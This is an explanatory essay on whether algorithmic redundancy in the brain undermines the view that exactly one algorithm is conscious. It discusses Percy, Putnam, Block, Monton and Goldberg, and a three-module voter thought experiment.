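# Algorithmic Redundancy in the Brain and the Question of Which Algorithm Is Conscious

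## What does it mean to say that an algorithm is conscious, and what is redundancy?

According to computational theories of consciousness, a brain is conscious because of an algorithm it runs, regardless of what the brain is physically made of. A system has algorithmic redundancy when more than one of its parts or processes can do the same computational job. If the brain is redundant in this sense, more than one of its processes may fit the description of the algorithm that makes it conscious.

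### Consciousness and computation

Consciousness in this debate means phenomenal consciousness, which is narrower than the everyday sense of the word. A system is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be that system, from its own point of view. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, give the feeling of a scraped knee and the taste of chocolate as examples. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, distinguish it from access consciousness, which a state has when the system can use its information to reason, report or act, and from self-consciousness, which is a system's awareness of itself as a subject. Even if a machine could report on its own states and model itself in some detail, it would remain an open question whether it felt anything.

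Computational theories rest on functionalism, the doctrine that a state counts as a pain or a belief because of the role it plays in a system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately simple example in which pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire to be out of that state, anxiety, and wincing or moaning. In humans, activity in certain nerve fibres may play this role. In a Martian with silicon insides, a quite different state may play it, and the Martian would then be in pain too.

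Computational functionalism is the view that running the right computation is enough for consciousness, whatever the system is made of. A functionalist can reject this view. As Chandaria and colleagues note, someone might think that the role of pain includes effects on hormones and survival instincts that go beyond data processing. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a critique of the computational view, traces it to the philosopher Hilary Putnam and the years after the arrival of the stored-program computer. In Putnam's early version, a mind is a machine with a table of instructions of the form "if in state S1 and given input I1, go into state S2 and produce output O1." Mental states are the states in the table. Most later functionalists gave up this format because each state in the table is a state of the whole machine, so the machine can be in only one at a time, whereas a person can have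 a pain and a belief at once.

The view that some computation is sufficient for consciousness is popular, especially among computer scientists, but contested. According to Chandaria and colleagues, it assumes that the brain's relevant dynamics are computable in principle, that real hardware could carry out the computation, and that a simulation would preserve whatever organisation mental states depend on. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth doubts that computation is sufficient and argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. Redundancy raises a different kind of difficulty, which arises only for those who already accept that some computation is sufficient.

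### Function, algorithm and implementation

An algorithm is a definite sequence of steps that turns inputs into outputs. In *Are algorithms always arbitrary?*, a draft on computational theories of mind, Percy (2024) points out that an algorithm has no effects until a physical system executes it. "This algorithm is conscious" is therefore shorthand for "a physical system is conscious because it runs this algorithm".

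The usual way to distinguish an algorithm from other aspects of a system comes from *Vision* (Marr, 1982), a book on how brains and machines see. Marr held that a system that processes information can be understood at three levels: what it computes, which algorithm it uses, and what material implements that algorithm. Multiplying 13 by 12 illustrates the difference.

- The function is the pairing of inputs with outputs: 13 and 12 go to 156, and likewise for every other pair of numbers.
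- One algorithm for it is repeated addition: start from 13 and add 13 eleven more times. Another is doubling: 13 becomes 26, then 52, then 104, and since 12 is 8 plus 4, the answer is 104 plus 52. Both arrive at 156, the first after eleven additions and the second after three doublings and one addition.
- The implementation is the relation between a physical system and the algorithm it runs, given by a mapping from physical states to the algorithm's states. A clerk with a pencil, a frame of beads and a silicon chip can all implement the doubling method.

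Percy remarks in a footnote that infinitely many algorithms produce the same pairing of inputs with outputs, because one can always add a step and undo it later, for example by subtracting one and then adding it back. Under a theory that ties consciousness to one exact sequence of steps, the version with the extra steps is a different algorithm.

Marr did not think the levels were fully independent. The task alone determines what a system has to compute, but the choice of algorithm also depends on the hardware, and Marr suggested that biological hardware might support parallel algorithms more readily than serial ones. Parallel hardware can also run two routes to the same result at the same time. Some accounts use more than three levels. Marr and Poggio, in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, used four, with a separate level for the commitment of an algorithm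 to particular mechanisms, and Chandaria and colleagues use five.

What the schemes share is the idea of grain, the level of detail at which someone describes a system's states and steps. Chandaria and colleagues give it a mathematical form. One map, *g*, takes each physical state of a system to a state of the algorithm. A second map, *h*, takes each state of the algorithm to a state in a still coarser description, which records only what the system computes. Both maps are many-to-one: under *g* the pencil and the chip end up at the same algorithm, and under *h* doubling and repeated addition end up at the same function. To say what consciousness depends on is then to choose a grain. The critical level, in their terms, is the coarsest description that still keeps every distinction relevant to consciousness. They place computational functionalism, as usually understood, at the level of the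 algorithm. If multiplying were the sort of activity that could be conscious, a change from pencil to chip would make no difference to the experience, and a change from doubling to repeated addition might. (The vocabulary is unfortunate here. Marr's "computational level" is the level of the function, one step coarser than the level that matters to most computational functionalists.)

Describing a system at the level of its algorithm does not fully determine how large each step should be. Percy allows steps as small as an instruction in machine code and as large as "produce the prime factors of X". To someone who counts "multiply" as a single step, the two methods above are the same algorithm. There is also a dispute over what determines which algorithm a physical system runs. Campero and colleagues report that Putnam and John Searle held that it depends on the observer, while David Chalmers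 and Gualtiero Piccinini look to causal or mechanistic facts. Chalmers, Piccinini and others have proposed formal conditions for when a system runs a given algorithm, which need separate treatment.

The existing candidates for the conscious algorithm are closer to architectures than to programs. In global workspace theory, specialised processes compete for access to a central workspace, which broadcasts the winning content to the rest of the system. In recurrent processing theory, the decisive feature is feedback from higher to lower areas of the cortex. Percy complained in 2024 that theorists appeal to complexity without specifying it. This matters for redundancy because it is hard to count the copies of an algorithm that nobody has specified.

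### Whether the inner steps matter

Computational functionalists disagree about whether an algorithm matters to consciousness or only the function it computes does. Campero and colleagues find both views in the literature. The first, which goes back to Alan Turing, requires only that a system produce the right outputs for its inputs, while the second holds that the method also matters. Pelczar makes a similar distinction in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition* and gives the two sides useful names.

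Input-output functionalism is the view that systems with identical input-output properties have identical mental properties. Pelczar defines a brain's input-output properties by how the states of its motor neurons depend on the earlier states of its sensory neurons. On this view, the nature of the "internal wiring" between them is irrelevant. Mainstream functionalists instead hold that a brain has a mind because of its global functional organisation, down to the processing in individual neurons, and that a system could match a brain's inputs and outputs exactly without having a mind.

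The standard test case is Blockhead, which is based on a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block. In Pelczar's version, surgeons take out a person's brain and connect the body by radio to a computer that runs an enormous workbook of spreadsheets. Each row has three cells, which hold a code for a possible state of the body's senses, a code for a state of its muscles, and the number of another sheet. At every moment the computer finds the incoming sensory pattern in the open sheet, sends out the muscle command beside it, and opens the sheet listed in the third cell. The sheets are filled in so that the body behaves exactly as it would have with its old brain. An input-output functionalist has to say that Blockhead has the person's mind. A mainstream functionalist can say that Blockhead isn't conscious, because looking up rows in a table is nothing like what the brain was doing.

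The question "Which algorithm is conscious?" is pressing only on the mainstream view that the steps between input and output matter to consciousness. Suppose a brain has two inner routes from a certain pattern of sensation to a certain movement, and either would suffice. For an input-output functionalist, the second route changes nothing, because the output still depends on the input in the same way. Pelczar defends a view of this kind, but it implies that Blockhead has a mind, which many philosophers are unwilling to accept. If the inner steps matter, a theorist needs to explain which of the two routes the experience depends on.

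A mainstream functionalist could try answering "all of it". Pelczar's definition concerns the organisation of the whole brain, including its redundant parts. It also holds that systems with similar organisation have correspondingly similar minds, so losing a redundant part need not change the mind much. The difficulty is greater for the view that consciousness depends on one exact algorithm within that organisation, with no step added or removed (the exact-algorithm view).

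Since David Lewis's work of 1972, functionalists have commonly defined mental states all at once, by taking a psychological theory, replacing each mental term with a variable, and asking which states of a creature fit the resulting pattern of causes and effects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they require each individual to fit the pattern in only one way, though different creatures may fit it in different ways. A brain in which two sets of states fit the pattern equally well would violate this requirement. Whether any real brain does so is a question for neuroscience.

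### Four kinds of redundancy

"Redundancy" covers several arrangements that are easy to run together. Four of them come up in arguments about the brain.

| Kind | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate redundancy | Several parts run the same algorithm. | An airliner carries three flight computers with the same program. |
| Degeneracy | Structurally different parts or processes yield the same result. | A cold body warms itself by shivering and by burning brown fat. |
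| Spare capacity | A system can lose components without any change in what it computes. | A bridge cable has more wires than its load requires. |
| Informational redundancy | An observer can read the same information from more than one part of a system. | A shop label shows the product number as a barcode and as digits. |

The cable doesn't compute anything, but the same point applies to what a thing computes as to what it does. The categories can overlap. If the airliner can fly on two of its three computers, the third is both a duplicate and spare capacity.

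They have different consequences for a theory of consciousness, as the multiplication example shows. A theorist might hold, absurdly, that the doubling method is the conscious one. If two clerks in an office both multiply 13 by 12 by doubling, the theorist knows which algorithm is conscious and is unsure only whether there is one experience for the office or one for each clerk. If one clerk doubles and the other adds repeatedly, which is a case of degeneracy, the theorist must say that the second clerk has no experience, even though both get 156. If the office switched between these two clerks from day to day, its consciousness would come and go while its work stayed the same.

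Spare capacity is less of a problem for the theorist because it doesn't introduce a rival algorithm. A clerk who calculates by doubling on an overlong sheet of paper can tear off the blank end without losing any step of the method. Whether the blank paper was ever part of the system that ran the algorithm depends on how finely we describe that system. Informational redundancy is even weaker evidence of a second process. If 156 appears both in the ledger and on the receipt, the office may still have done the sum only once.

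A patient who loses brain tissue but keeps an ability may have had a second copy of the process, a different process with the same result, or more tissue than the process needed. The preserved ability alone doesn't show which, and only the first two give a theory of consciousness more than one process to choose from.

Very few works address the problem directly. Percy considers the suggestion that one particular algorithm "and only that algorithm" suffices for consciousness, and observes in a single sentence that this must be reconciled with the plausible presence of algorithmic redundancy in the human brain. The strength of the objection depends on the kind of redundancy, which Percy does not specify in that sentence. If a brain runs the algorithm that is supposed to make it conscious several times over, or reaches the same result by several algorithms, which of these processes is the conscious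 one, and how many experiences does the brain have?

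## Why would only one exact algorithm be conscious?

A brain exchanges heat, light, pressure and chemicals with its surroundings, and nothing in physics marks where its algorithm stops. If running a certain algorithm makes a brain conscious, a larger system that contains the brain seems to run that algorithm too. A computational functionalist then has to explain why the larger system isn't conscious. One explanation is the exact-algorithm view, according to which only the part that runs the conscious algorithm, with nothing added, has the experience.

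### Three choices in reading an algorithm off a system

A system's physical structure determines how its states change over time, but Percy argues that it doesn't determine which algorithm the system runs. To describe the system as running an algorithm, someone has to choose where the system ends and its environment begins, which of its physical features count as inputs and outputs, and what their states mean. Percy calls these choices arbitrary because nothing in the system favours one option over the others.

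The choice of inputs and outputs is easiest to see in a small circuit. Percy describes one with two inputs, A and B, and two outputs, X and Y, each of which can be 0 or 1.

| Inputs A and B | Output X | Output Y |
|---|---|---|
| Both are 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One is 1 and the other is 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both are 1 | 0 | 1 |

Someone who reads only the circuit's output X sees an XOR gate, which gives 1 when exactly one input is 1. Someone who reads only output Y sees an AND gate, which gives 1 when both inputs are 1. Someone who reads both sees an adder, which gives the sum of A and B in binary, with Y as the carry digit. The algorithm they see also depends on which inputs vary. If B stays at 1, X reverses A and Y copies it. The circuit behaves the same way throughout, and nothing in it makes one of these algorithms the real one. Percy gives the household example of a grandfather clock, which divides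 half a day into twelve equal parts for someone who watches the hour marks and into eleven for someone who watches for the hands to overlap.

Even after settling on the inputs and outputs, an observer can interpret their states in different ways. The digits 100 stand for a hundred in decimal and for four in binary. The interpretation can also change which logical operation a device computes. Suppose a gate works with three voltages, and its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium in all other cases. If high counts as 1 and low as 0, the gate computes AND when medium counts as 0 and OR when medium counts as 1. Percy credits an example of this kind to the philosopher Oron Shagrir. John Searle went much further and suggested that, under some assignment of 0s and 1s, the atoms in a wall would match a word-processing program. Percy thinks later definitions of computation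 largely resolve this problem because they also require a system to respond correctly to different inputs, and an observer would have to find a new assignment for the wall after every keystroke.

The algorithm's boundary is the hardest part to define. Engineers can shield a system from most outside influences, but not from the gravity of other objects. Percy imagines a blind user who types a maths question into a laptop. A robot reads the question from the monitor, works out the answer and speaks it aloud. For someone interested in the laptop, the algorithm ends at the monitor, but for the user it ends at the robot's voice. The robot's use of light and sound as well as electricity is a weak reason to call the laptop and robot two systems, because a laptop may itself combine electrical, magnetic and optical parts and still count as one computer.

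In everyday computing this ambiguity doesn't matter, because users choose whichever description suits them. Percy argues that a theory of consciousness cannot rely on such a choice. An observer who decides which algorithm a brain runs must already have a point of view, which is what the theory was supposed to explain. If the observer's choice were decisive, one person could also make another conscious or unconscious by describing their brain differently.

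Some computational theories can tolerate two of the three choices. If consciousness depends only on a pattern of causes and effects, it doesn't matter what the states mean, although this is harder to accept for theorists who think a conscious state must represent something. A theorist can also allow every choice of inputs and outputs, so that a system runs every algorithm its structure allows and the circuit above is an XOR gate, an AND gate and an adder at once. Whether consciousness is then everywhere depends on how rare the conscious algorithm is. Some philosophers have argued that ordinary objects have so many parts that they almost certainly contain every pattern. Percy replies that a vast number of arrangements need not provide a vast number of mechanisms. A billion grains of sand on a plain can form an enormous variety of heaps, but each grain can fall to the surface only once, so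 their movements cannot form a long computation. Rarity doesn't help with the choice of boundary, because that problem arises within a brain that already runs the conscious algorithm.

### How one brain comes to have many minds

Suppose a person whose brain runs the conscious algorithm is standing in a river. The water pushes against the person's legs and the legs disturb the water, so the two form one causal system. Everything that happens in the brain also happens in this larger system. A future theory might well show that no river is conscious, but Percy argues that it still couldn't rule out consciousness in the person and river combined, since one component is complex enough to run the right algorithm. The same reasoning applies if we add the riverbanks, and to every wider system. The result is near-panpsychism, the view that very many ordinary or overlapping systems are conscious.

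A whole need not share the properties of its parts. A street, for example, contains houses but is not a house. But a functionalist who gives this response needs a reason to apply it to consciousness, and the usual definitions don't supply one. Block explains in *Troubles with Functionalism* that a system with a mind needs to have the right organisation under at least one specification of its inputs and outputs, not under every one. Block wasn't writing about rivers, but the combination of person and river seems to qualify by his standard, because one can specify the signals in the person's sensory nerves as its inputs and those in the motor nerves as its outputs.

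Dividing a brain more finely can also multiply minds. In *The problem of the many minds*, Monton and Goldberg (2006) argue that an ordinary working brain has infinitely many. They assume that mental properties depend on properties of the brain, that the universe consists of particles with some width, and that each particle consists of infinitely many persisting points of stuff. Their argument from these assumptions has three steps.

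1. Imagine a world of particles without any width, which move just as the centres of our particles do. For a functionalist, a brain in that world has the same mental life as the matching brain in ours, because its particles play the same causal roles.
2. Now go back to our world and pick one point from inside each particle of the brain. These points move in almost the same way as the widthless particles, so they also give rise to a mind.
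3. Each particle contains infinitely many points, so one can make infinitely many such selections without using any point twice. Each selection gives rise to its own mind, and all of these minds have the same experiences.

Someone might object that minds with identical experiences are one mind. Monton and Goldberg reply with the example of Fred and Ralph, who happen to have exactly the same daydream for a while. It would be strange to say that one of their minds disappears when the daydream starts and comes back when it ends. Another possible objection is that particles act on each other but the points inside them don't. Monton and Goldberg answer that a particle cannot split, so if one point in it had gone elsewhere, the whole particle would have gone too and would never have deflected its neighbour. The assumption about particles is the most doubtful part of the argument, and they admit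 that physics may not support it. They present their conclusion as another problem for functionalists to solve, not as a refutation of functionalism.

The "hard problem of the many", which Jonathan Simon presented in 2017, concerns minds that overlap almost completely. It descends from Peter Unger's puzzle about clouds. A cloud has no sharp edge, so millions of slightly different collections of droplets could equally well count as the cloud. In *The Mental Problems of the Many*, Unger applied similar reasoning to himself and counted many billions of human bodies where he had thought there was one. *Materialism and Mental Manyism* (Segal, 2025) sets out the steps. If a person is a material object, some collection of particles makes up that person. Very many other collections differ from it by only a few particles, and each makes up an object of its own. These objects are so similar to the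 person that they must be conscious if the person is. So there are very many conscious beings where there seemed to be one.

Simon drew attention to the moral consequences. Cutter, in *The Many-Subjects Argument against Physicalism*, quotes his principle that, other things being equal, one ought to relieve the pain of more experiencers rather than fewer. Larger people contain more of these overlapping candidates, so, Segal reports, the principle implies that a donor choosing between two patients who need a kidney should favour the one with the greater surface area. Roelofs, in *No Such Thing as Too Many Minds* (2024), rejects the idea that overlapping minds are absurd. According to Segal, Roelofs accepts Simon's principle only if almost identical experiencers count as one. Segal finds it far more plausible to count each separately.

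### The exact-algorithm reply

Percy suggests that computational theories appeal to people because they offer three benefits. The first is causal relevance, because algorithms turn sensory information into action, which might explain why evolution favoured consciousness. The second is substrate neutrality, meaning that any material can support consciousness if it can carry out the right steps. The third is that these theories seem to discriminate between systems, so that people and perhaps some machines are conscious while rivers and solar systems are not. Percy's trilemma is that every account examined so far comes under pressure to weaken at least one of these benefits.

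Attempts to fix the boundary show how this happens. A theorist might look for a physical property with a hard edge, such as quantum entanglement, and say that a conscious system ends where the entanglement ends. But a computer can simulate entanglement without any entanglement occurring inside it. Unless such simulations turn out to fail, the requirement would arbitrarily limit consciousness to certain materials and so weaken substrate neutrality. A theorist could also require every step of the conscious algorithm to use the same kind of physical process, for example only electrical ones. Percy sees no natural reason for such a rule, given how freely ordinary computers combine different processes. A third possibility is to accept that all the larger systems are conscious too, and to give up on discriminating between them. (Integrated information theory has an exclusion rule for such cases,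 which Percy thinks sacrifices causal relevance.)

The exact-algorithm reply is meant to fix the boundary while avoiding these problems. Adding any causal step at the edge of the conscious algorithm produces a different algorithm. According to the reply, this different algorithm is not conscious, even if the billions of original steps carry on as before. Percy writes that consciousness resides only in the subpart "exactly coterminous" with the conscious algorithm.

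The clerks from the multiplication example illustrate this. Suppose again that multiplying by doubling is conscious. One clerk works out 156 by doubling, and a colleague copies the number onto a receipt. The first clerk is conscious, but the office as a whole isn't, because it has run a longer algorithm that also includes writing the receipt. Similarly, the person standing in the river still has experiences, but the combination of person and river has none.

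The view that only one exact algorithm is conscious might attract a computational functionalist because the conscious part still turns inputs into outputs and can still consist of any suitable material, while the larger systems that contain it are excluded. No observer has to decide where the boundary lies, provided that the theory specifies the algorithm and there is a fact about which part of the world runs it.

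The reply excludes systems that run extra steps, but it doesn't remove the surplus minds that arise when several systems run the same steps, and Percy does not claim that it does. In Monton and Goldberg's argument, each selection of points goes through the same steps as the brain, with none added, so if the points run an algorithm at all, they run exactly the right one. The overlapping candidates in Simon's problem are also hard to exclude. A brain and the same brain minus one atom probably run the same algorithm when described at the level of neurons, so requiring an exact match gives no reason to prefer one of them.

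Percy has other doubts, one of which concerns variation between related brains. People presume that their parents and children are conscious, and evolution has altered brains a great deal. Some additions and changes to a conscious system must therefore leave it conscious, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a single extra step determines whether a system is conscious.

How serious this is depends on the kind of change. If a child's brain ran its parent's algorithm followed by a few extra steps, a defender of the reply could treat the extra steps like the river and say that the part running the original algorithm is conscious. A change in the middle of the algorithm is much more serious. If the child's brain carries out an inner step differently, there may be no part of it that runs the parent's algorithm, and the strict view then implies that at most one of the two is conscious.

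A defender could relax the view to permit some changes but not others. Percy doubts that anyone could give a natural reason for where to draw the line. Such a reason would probably either favour certain materials or rely on a sudden, unexplained threshold. The defender could instead describe the algorithm more coarsely, so that parent and child run the same one despite differences in detail. I think this is the better answer to the problem of relatives, but a coarse description may fit too many other things.

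Percy makes this complaint about global workspace theory. In a minimal sense, a system broadcasts information globally whenever the state of one node feeds into two others that use it differently, and many simple devices meet that condition. There may be a level of detail at which all human brains run the same algorithm and laptops don't, but theorists haven't yet specified it.

Percy's other doubt, which comes directly after the point about relatives, is about redundancy in the human brain. Percy cites no neuroscience for it and does not explain the conflict.

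### Putnam's clause and Block's criticism

One of the founding texts of functionalism contains an earlier restriction on which systems can have experiences. Putnam (1975), in *The nature of mental states*, proposed that pain is a functional state of a whole organism. He treated organisms as probabilistic automata, whose machine tables give only the probability of each next state and each output. A "Description" of a system, in his terminology, is a true statement that the system has states connected to each other, and to its inputs and outputs, by the probabilities in a particular table. His hypothesis has four conditions:

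1. Every organism that can feel pain is a probabilistic automaton.
2. Every such organism has at least one Description of an appropriate kind.
3. No such organism divides into parts that each have a Description of that kind.
4. For each Description of that kind, certain sensory inputs are special, and the organism is in pain exactly when it receives some of them.

Putnam recognised that a single physical system can realise many automata at once. He called the first condition empty because everything is a probabilistic automaton under some Description. The second condition requires only one suitable Description, so it could admit strange candidates, and Putnam added the third to prevent a swarm of bees from counting as a single pain-feeler. If each bee can feel pain and the swarm as a whole also has a suitable Description, then without the third condition the swarm would have a pain of its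 own in addition to the pains of the bees.

Block regards Putnam's clause as an ad hoc way of getting rid of counterexamples. His own counterexample is a system of a billion people with two-way radios who carry out the machine table of one human mind for an hour and control an artificial body. He doubts that there is anything it is like to be this system. He argues that no version of the clause gives the right results, although the clause might seem to exclude his example.

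If the clause applies only when all the parts are sentient, it fails to exclude the billion people, because their system also includes a mechanical body and sense organs. If it applies whenever any part is sentient, it implies that pregnant women and people with sentient parasites cannot feel pain. Block therefore considers a version that applies only when the sentient parts are crucial to giving the whole its organisation. He objects to this version by imagining a region of space where tiny intelligent people fly spaceships the size of electrons and protons. They imitate our kind of matter so well that human settlers can eat and breathe the imitation, and after a few years the settlers' bodies consist mainly of spaceships. Block thinks the settlers would feel pain as before, since their synapses still work the same way.

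The choice of version also matters for the person in the river. A river isn't sentient, so the version that requires all the parts to be sentient would not rule out pain in the combination. The other two versions would rule it out, but they face Block's objections. The exact-algorithm view avoids the problem about pregnancy, because a pregnant woman's brain can run the conscious algorithm whatever else her body contains. The spaceships are harder for the view, because the settlers' brains run the same steps as before at the grain of neurons but many more at the grain of the tiny crews. A defender would have to say which grain counts.

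Oddly, Putnam's clause would also mean that if each half of a redundant brain had a suitable Description on its own, the whole brain could not feel pain, although each half might.

Theodore Sider has defended a rule that favours the largest candidate. As Cutter explains it, Sider holds that consciousness is a maximal property, like being a house. All of a house except one window could be a house on its own, but it isn't one while it is part of a larger house. Similarly, a person's brain isn't conscious while it is part of a larger thing of the right kind, namely the person. Cutter calls this "a wretched subterfuge". If part of a person is internally just like someone in excruciating pain, belonging to something bigger doesn't make its state any less bad. The rule would also have an awkward result in the river case, because if the combination were of the right kind, it would be conscious and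 the person would not. Percy raises the same difficulty for a proposal, discussed by Shagrir, to select the algorithm that no other algorithm implies.

Neither Putnam nor Sider defends the exact-algorithm view. Putnam allowed that organisms with quite different machine tables could feel pain, as long as the tables were of the right kind, and Sider's rule is about parts and wholes rather than steps. Percy attributes the view to nobody and raises it only as a way computational functionalists might avoid the conclusion that very many systems are conscious, which Percy prefers to accept. The online record of Percy's draft lists no citations of it, so nobody seems to have defended the view since.

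## How does redundancy threaten the exact-algorithm view?

The exact-algorithm view can exclude the combination of person and river because of its extra steps, but it would be much harder for the view to exclude a second part of the same brain that ran exactly the right steps. If a brain had several such parts, the view would seem to imply that the brain contained several conscious subjects, though we normally assume there is one. Percy doesn't develop this objection, so the detailed version below is a reconstruction.

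### Three modules and a voter

Engineers sometimes build this kind of redundancy into machines. The mathematician John von Neumann explained how in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), a series of lectures on making dependable machines from parts that sometimes fail. His basic idea was to feed the same information into several identical machines at once and trust the result that most of them give.

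Suppose that A is the conscious algorithm, and that an engineer builds a creature with three modules in its head. Each module receives the same signals from the creature's eyes and ears, runs A from start to finish, and answers yes or no to the question of whether to move. A voter passes on the answer that at least two modules give, and the creature's one body acts on it. (A real conscious algorithm would presumably have richer outputs, but with yes-or-no answers there is always a clear majority.)

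Let *p* be the probability that a module gives the right answer, and assume the modules fail independently and the voter never fails. All three modules are right with probability *p*³, and exactly two are right with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*). The creature is therefore right with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. If *p* is 0.9, this is 0.972, so the two additional modules reduce the error rate from 10% to 2.8%.

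If *p* is below 0.5, the majority is usually wrong and the creature does worse than a single module. The voter can also make mistakes, and because it acts last, the creature can never be more reliable than its voter. With a voter that errs 1% of the time, von Neumann's formula gives an error rate of about 3.7%.

### The argument in steps

With A as the conscious algorithm, the objection runs as follows.

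1. A system is conscious if and only if it runs A, with no step added or removed.
2. A part of a brain can be such a system.
3. In an ordinary waking brain, several distinct parts run A at the same time.
4. Distinct parts that each run A are distinct subjects, each with its own experience.
5. So an ordinary brain contains several subjects.
6. But an ordinary brain contains only one subject.

The last two claims contradict each other, so anyone who accepts that there is only one subject has to reject one of the first four. According to the objection, we should give up the exact-algorithm view, which consists of the first two.

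A defender of the exact-algorithm view cannot easily drop the claim that parts count, because the conscious person in the river is only part of the combination. The claim that several parts of the brain run A is stronger than Percy's remark about redundancy, and the claims about the number of subjects are not Percy's.

Kanai and Ma (2026) give some support for counting each run of A separately. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, they defend a computational account on which consciousness depends on a system's own causal organisation. On whether two simulations with the same organisation would produce one consciousness or two, they argue that there would be two instances of the process, just as two similar brains are not one person. But they have physically separate systems in mind, and one could agree with them about those while denying that three modules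 with the same senses and the same body are three subjects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has examined this question using brains with parallel circuits.

People report a single stream of experience, but this does little to show that an ordinary brain contains only one subject. If each of the creature's three modules were a subject, each would find only its own experience when it reflected on itself, and the voter would still send a single answer to the mouth. The creature would therefore describe itself as one subject whether it contained one or three. The case for a single subject rests mostly on simplicity and on our ordinary assumptions about people.

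A defender could therefore accept the extra subjects, but the view would then lose much of its appeal. Someone who accepts three subjects in one brain has less reason to reject another in the river.

The creature alone doesn't refute the view, because it is an imaginary machine and our intuitions about how many subjects it contains may be unreliable. Kanai and Ma make a similar point about the strange systems in Block's thought experiments. They argue that if such a system met the conditions of the correct theory, its strangeness would not be a reason to deny that it is conscious. We have firmer beliefs about ourselves, so the objection is stronger if human brains are like the creature, and showing that they are requires a premise from neuroscience.

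### Three readings of "only this algorithm"

The claim that only one algorithm is conscious can mean at least three different things.

- **Nothing extra:** a system that runs A and anything else is not conscious.
- **Exact part:** the conscious thing is exactly the part of a system that runs A.
- **No nesting:** no conscious system contains another conscious system.

Percy moves from "nothing extra" to "exact part" with the phrase "in other words", but the two are not equivalent. The creature as a whole runs A three times and then takes a vote. If nothing extra is allowed, the creature is not conscious, but its modules might still be. If the rule applied only to whole animals, no human would be conscious either, since a human brain also regulates breathing and does much else besides running A. To avoid this, a defender has to adopt the "exact part" reading, on which any part of the animal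 that runs A and does nothing more is conscious.

In the creature, three parts fit this description. Percy writes of "the subpart" that coincides with the algorithm, as though there could be only one. A defender might make this assumption a rule, so that A produces consciousness only if exactly one part of an animal runs it. The creature would then have no experience while all three modules worked. It would become conscious when two of them broke, at which point the broken modules could start to outvote the working one. It is hard to believe that an animal could gain consciousness through damage that makes its behaviour worse.

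A rule against nesting, such as Putnam's clause about swarms of bees, prevents the creature and its modules from all being conscious. Since the modules run exactly A and the whole creature doesn't, the creature is not conscious. But none of the modules contains another, so the rule doesn't reduce their number. A rule that favoured the whole over its parts would give the intuitive answer of one subject, but a defender of the exact-algorithm view can't adopt it because the whole creature runs the wrong algorithm.

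The problem of too many subjects can also arise for machines without separate modules. The *Report on Candidate Computational Indicators for Conscious Valenced Experience* (2024) lists "slicing problems" among the unresolved difficulties for computational functionalism. According to these arguments, one computation could be divided into several, each with its own experience. The creature is a simpler case because its modules are already separate.

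### What happens when a module fails

Suppose one of the creature's modules breaks permanently. As long as the other two work properly, they outvote the broken one, and the creature answers and moves as before. But on the "exact part" reading, it used to contain three subjects and now contains two. If the creature was in pain at the time, one of the subjects in pain has gone, and nobody could tell by watching.

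The loss can be detected in principle. If the broken module always gives the wrong answer, the voter is right only when both of the others are right, so its chance of being right falls from 0.972 to 0.81. Someone who kept a long record of the creature's mistakes would eventually notice, as would an engineer who opened its head. But no single correct answer would reveal the loss. The creature couldn't report it either, because the voter passes on only the winning answer, not the vote count.

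Temporary errors raise a similar problem. A module that makes a mistake departs from the steps of A, assuming the mistake occurs in the steps and not in the wire to the voter. With *p* at 0.9, the number of modules that carry out A correctly varies from one occasion to the next.

| Modules that carry out A correctly | Probability | Answer the voter passes on |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.729 | Right |
| 2 | 0.243 | Right |
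| 1 | 0.027 | Wrong |
| 0 | 0.001 | Wrong |

Almost a quarter of the time, the creature gives the right answer with one of its three subjects missing. One could reply that a module runs A as long as it is generally disposed to carry out the right steps, even if it occasionally makes an error. This would stop the number of subjects from changing from moment to moment, but it wouldn't help when a module fails permanently.

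A computational functionalist may accept that damage inside a system can change its experience even if its behaviour stays the same. David Chalmers has argued that it would be hard to explain how experience could change while a system's detailed functional organisation stayed the same, but the creature's organisation does change when a module breaks. Oddly, though, a whole subject can disappear from the creature without affecting the remaining modules.

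A defender could also relax the demand for an exact match. Kanai and Ma first define sameness of organisation strictly. The two systems' states must correspond one to one, and the systems must respond in matching ways to every relevant intervention. They acknowledge that this is too strict for real brains, which are noisy, changeable and partly random. For real systems, they propose a measure of the distance between two organisations, and they assume that a small difference in organisation makes only a small difference to consciousness.

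If small differences in organisation matter only a little, a module could make a trivial slip and remain conscious. But a system that runs A and then adds one trivial step should also have nearly the same experience as a system that runs A alone. A module together with the wire that carries its answer to the voter might then be another conscious subject, which threatens the reason for excluding larger systems. A defender of the exact-algorithm view would need a measure on which slips inside the algorithm are small differences and additions at its edge are large ones, and it isn't clear what could justify that.

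### Different algorithms and spare parts

So far, all three modules have run the same algorithm. Suppose the engineer replaces one with a module that always reaches the same answer by a different algorithm, B. This is a case of degeneracy. Kanai and Ma describe two small circuits that show how such algorithms can differ.

The first circuit is a loop with two memory cells, *x* and *y*. At each step, *x* takes the old value of *y*, and *y* becomes 1 if exactly one of the old *x* and the incoming signal is 1. The output is the value of *x*. The second circuit does the same calculation with a row of cells, using a new pair for each step, and signals travel only forwards along the row. The two circuits give the same outputs for any stream of inputs no longer than the row.

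An experimenter could still tell them apart by interfering with them. In the loop, holding the single cell *y* at 1 affects everything that happens afterwards. To produce the same effect in the row, the experimenter would have to hold a whole series of cells at 1. Kanai and Ma conclude that the circuits have different internal organisations, even though they count as the same when judged only by their inputs and outputs. A theorist who thinks feedback is essential to consciousness could say that the loop has the right organisation and the row doesn't. (Kanai and Ma do not suggest that a circuit this simple is conscious, and they leave open whether feedback matters.)

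If two of the creature's modules use loops and the third uses a row, this theorist has a definite answer about which modules are conscious. But the modules always agree, so nothing the creature says or does is evidence for the loop over the row.

The theorist faces a further problem if the engineer replaces the voter with a switch that lets only the row control the body. The loops may keep running, and by the theorist's standard they would keep having experiences, but those experiences would not influence what the creature does. The theorist would lose the first benefit on Percy's list, that consciousness affects action.

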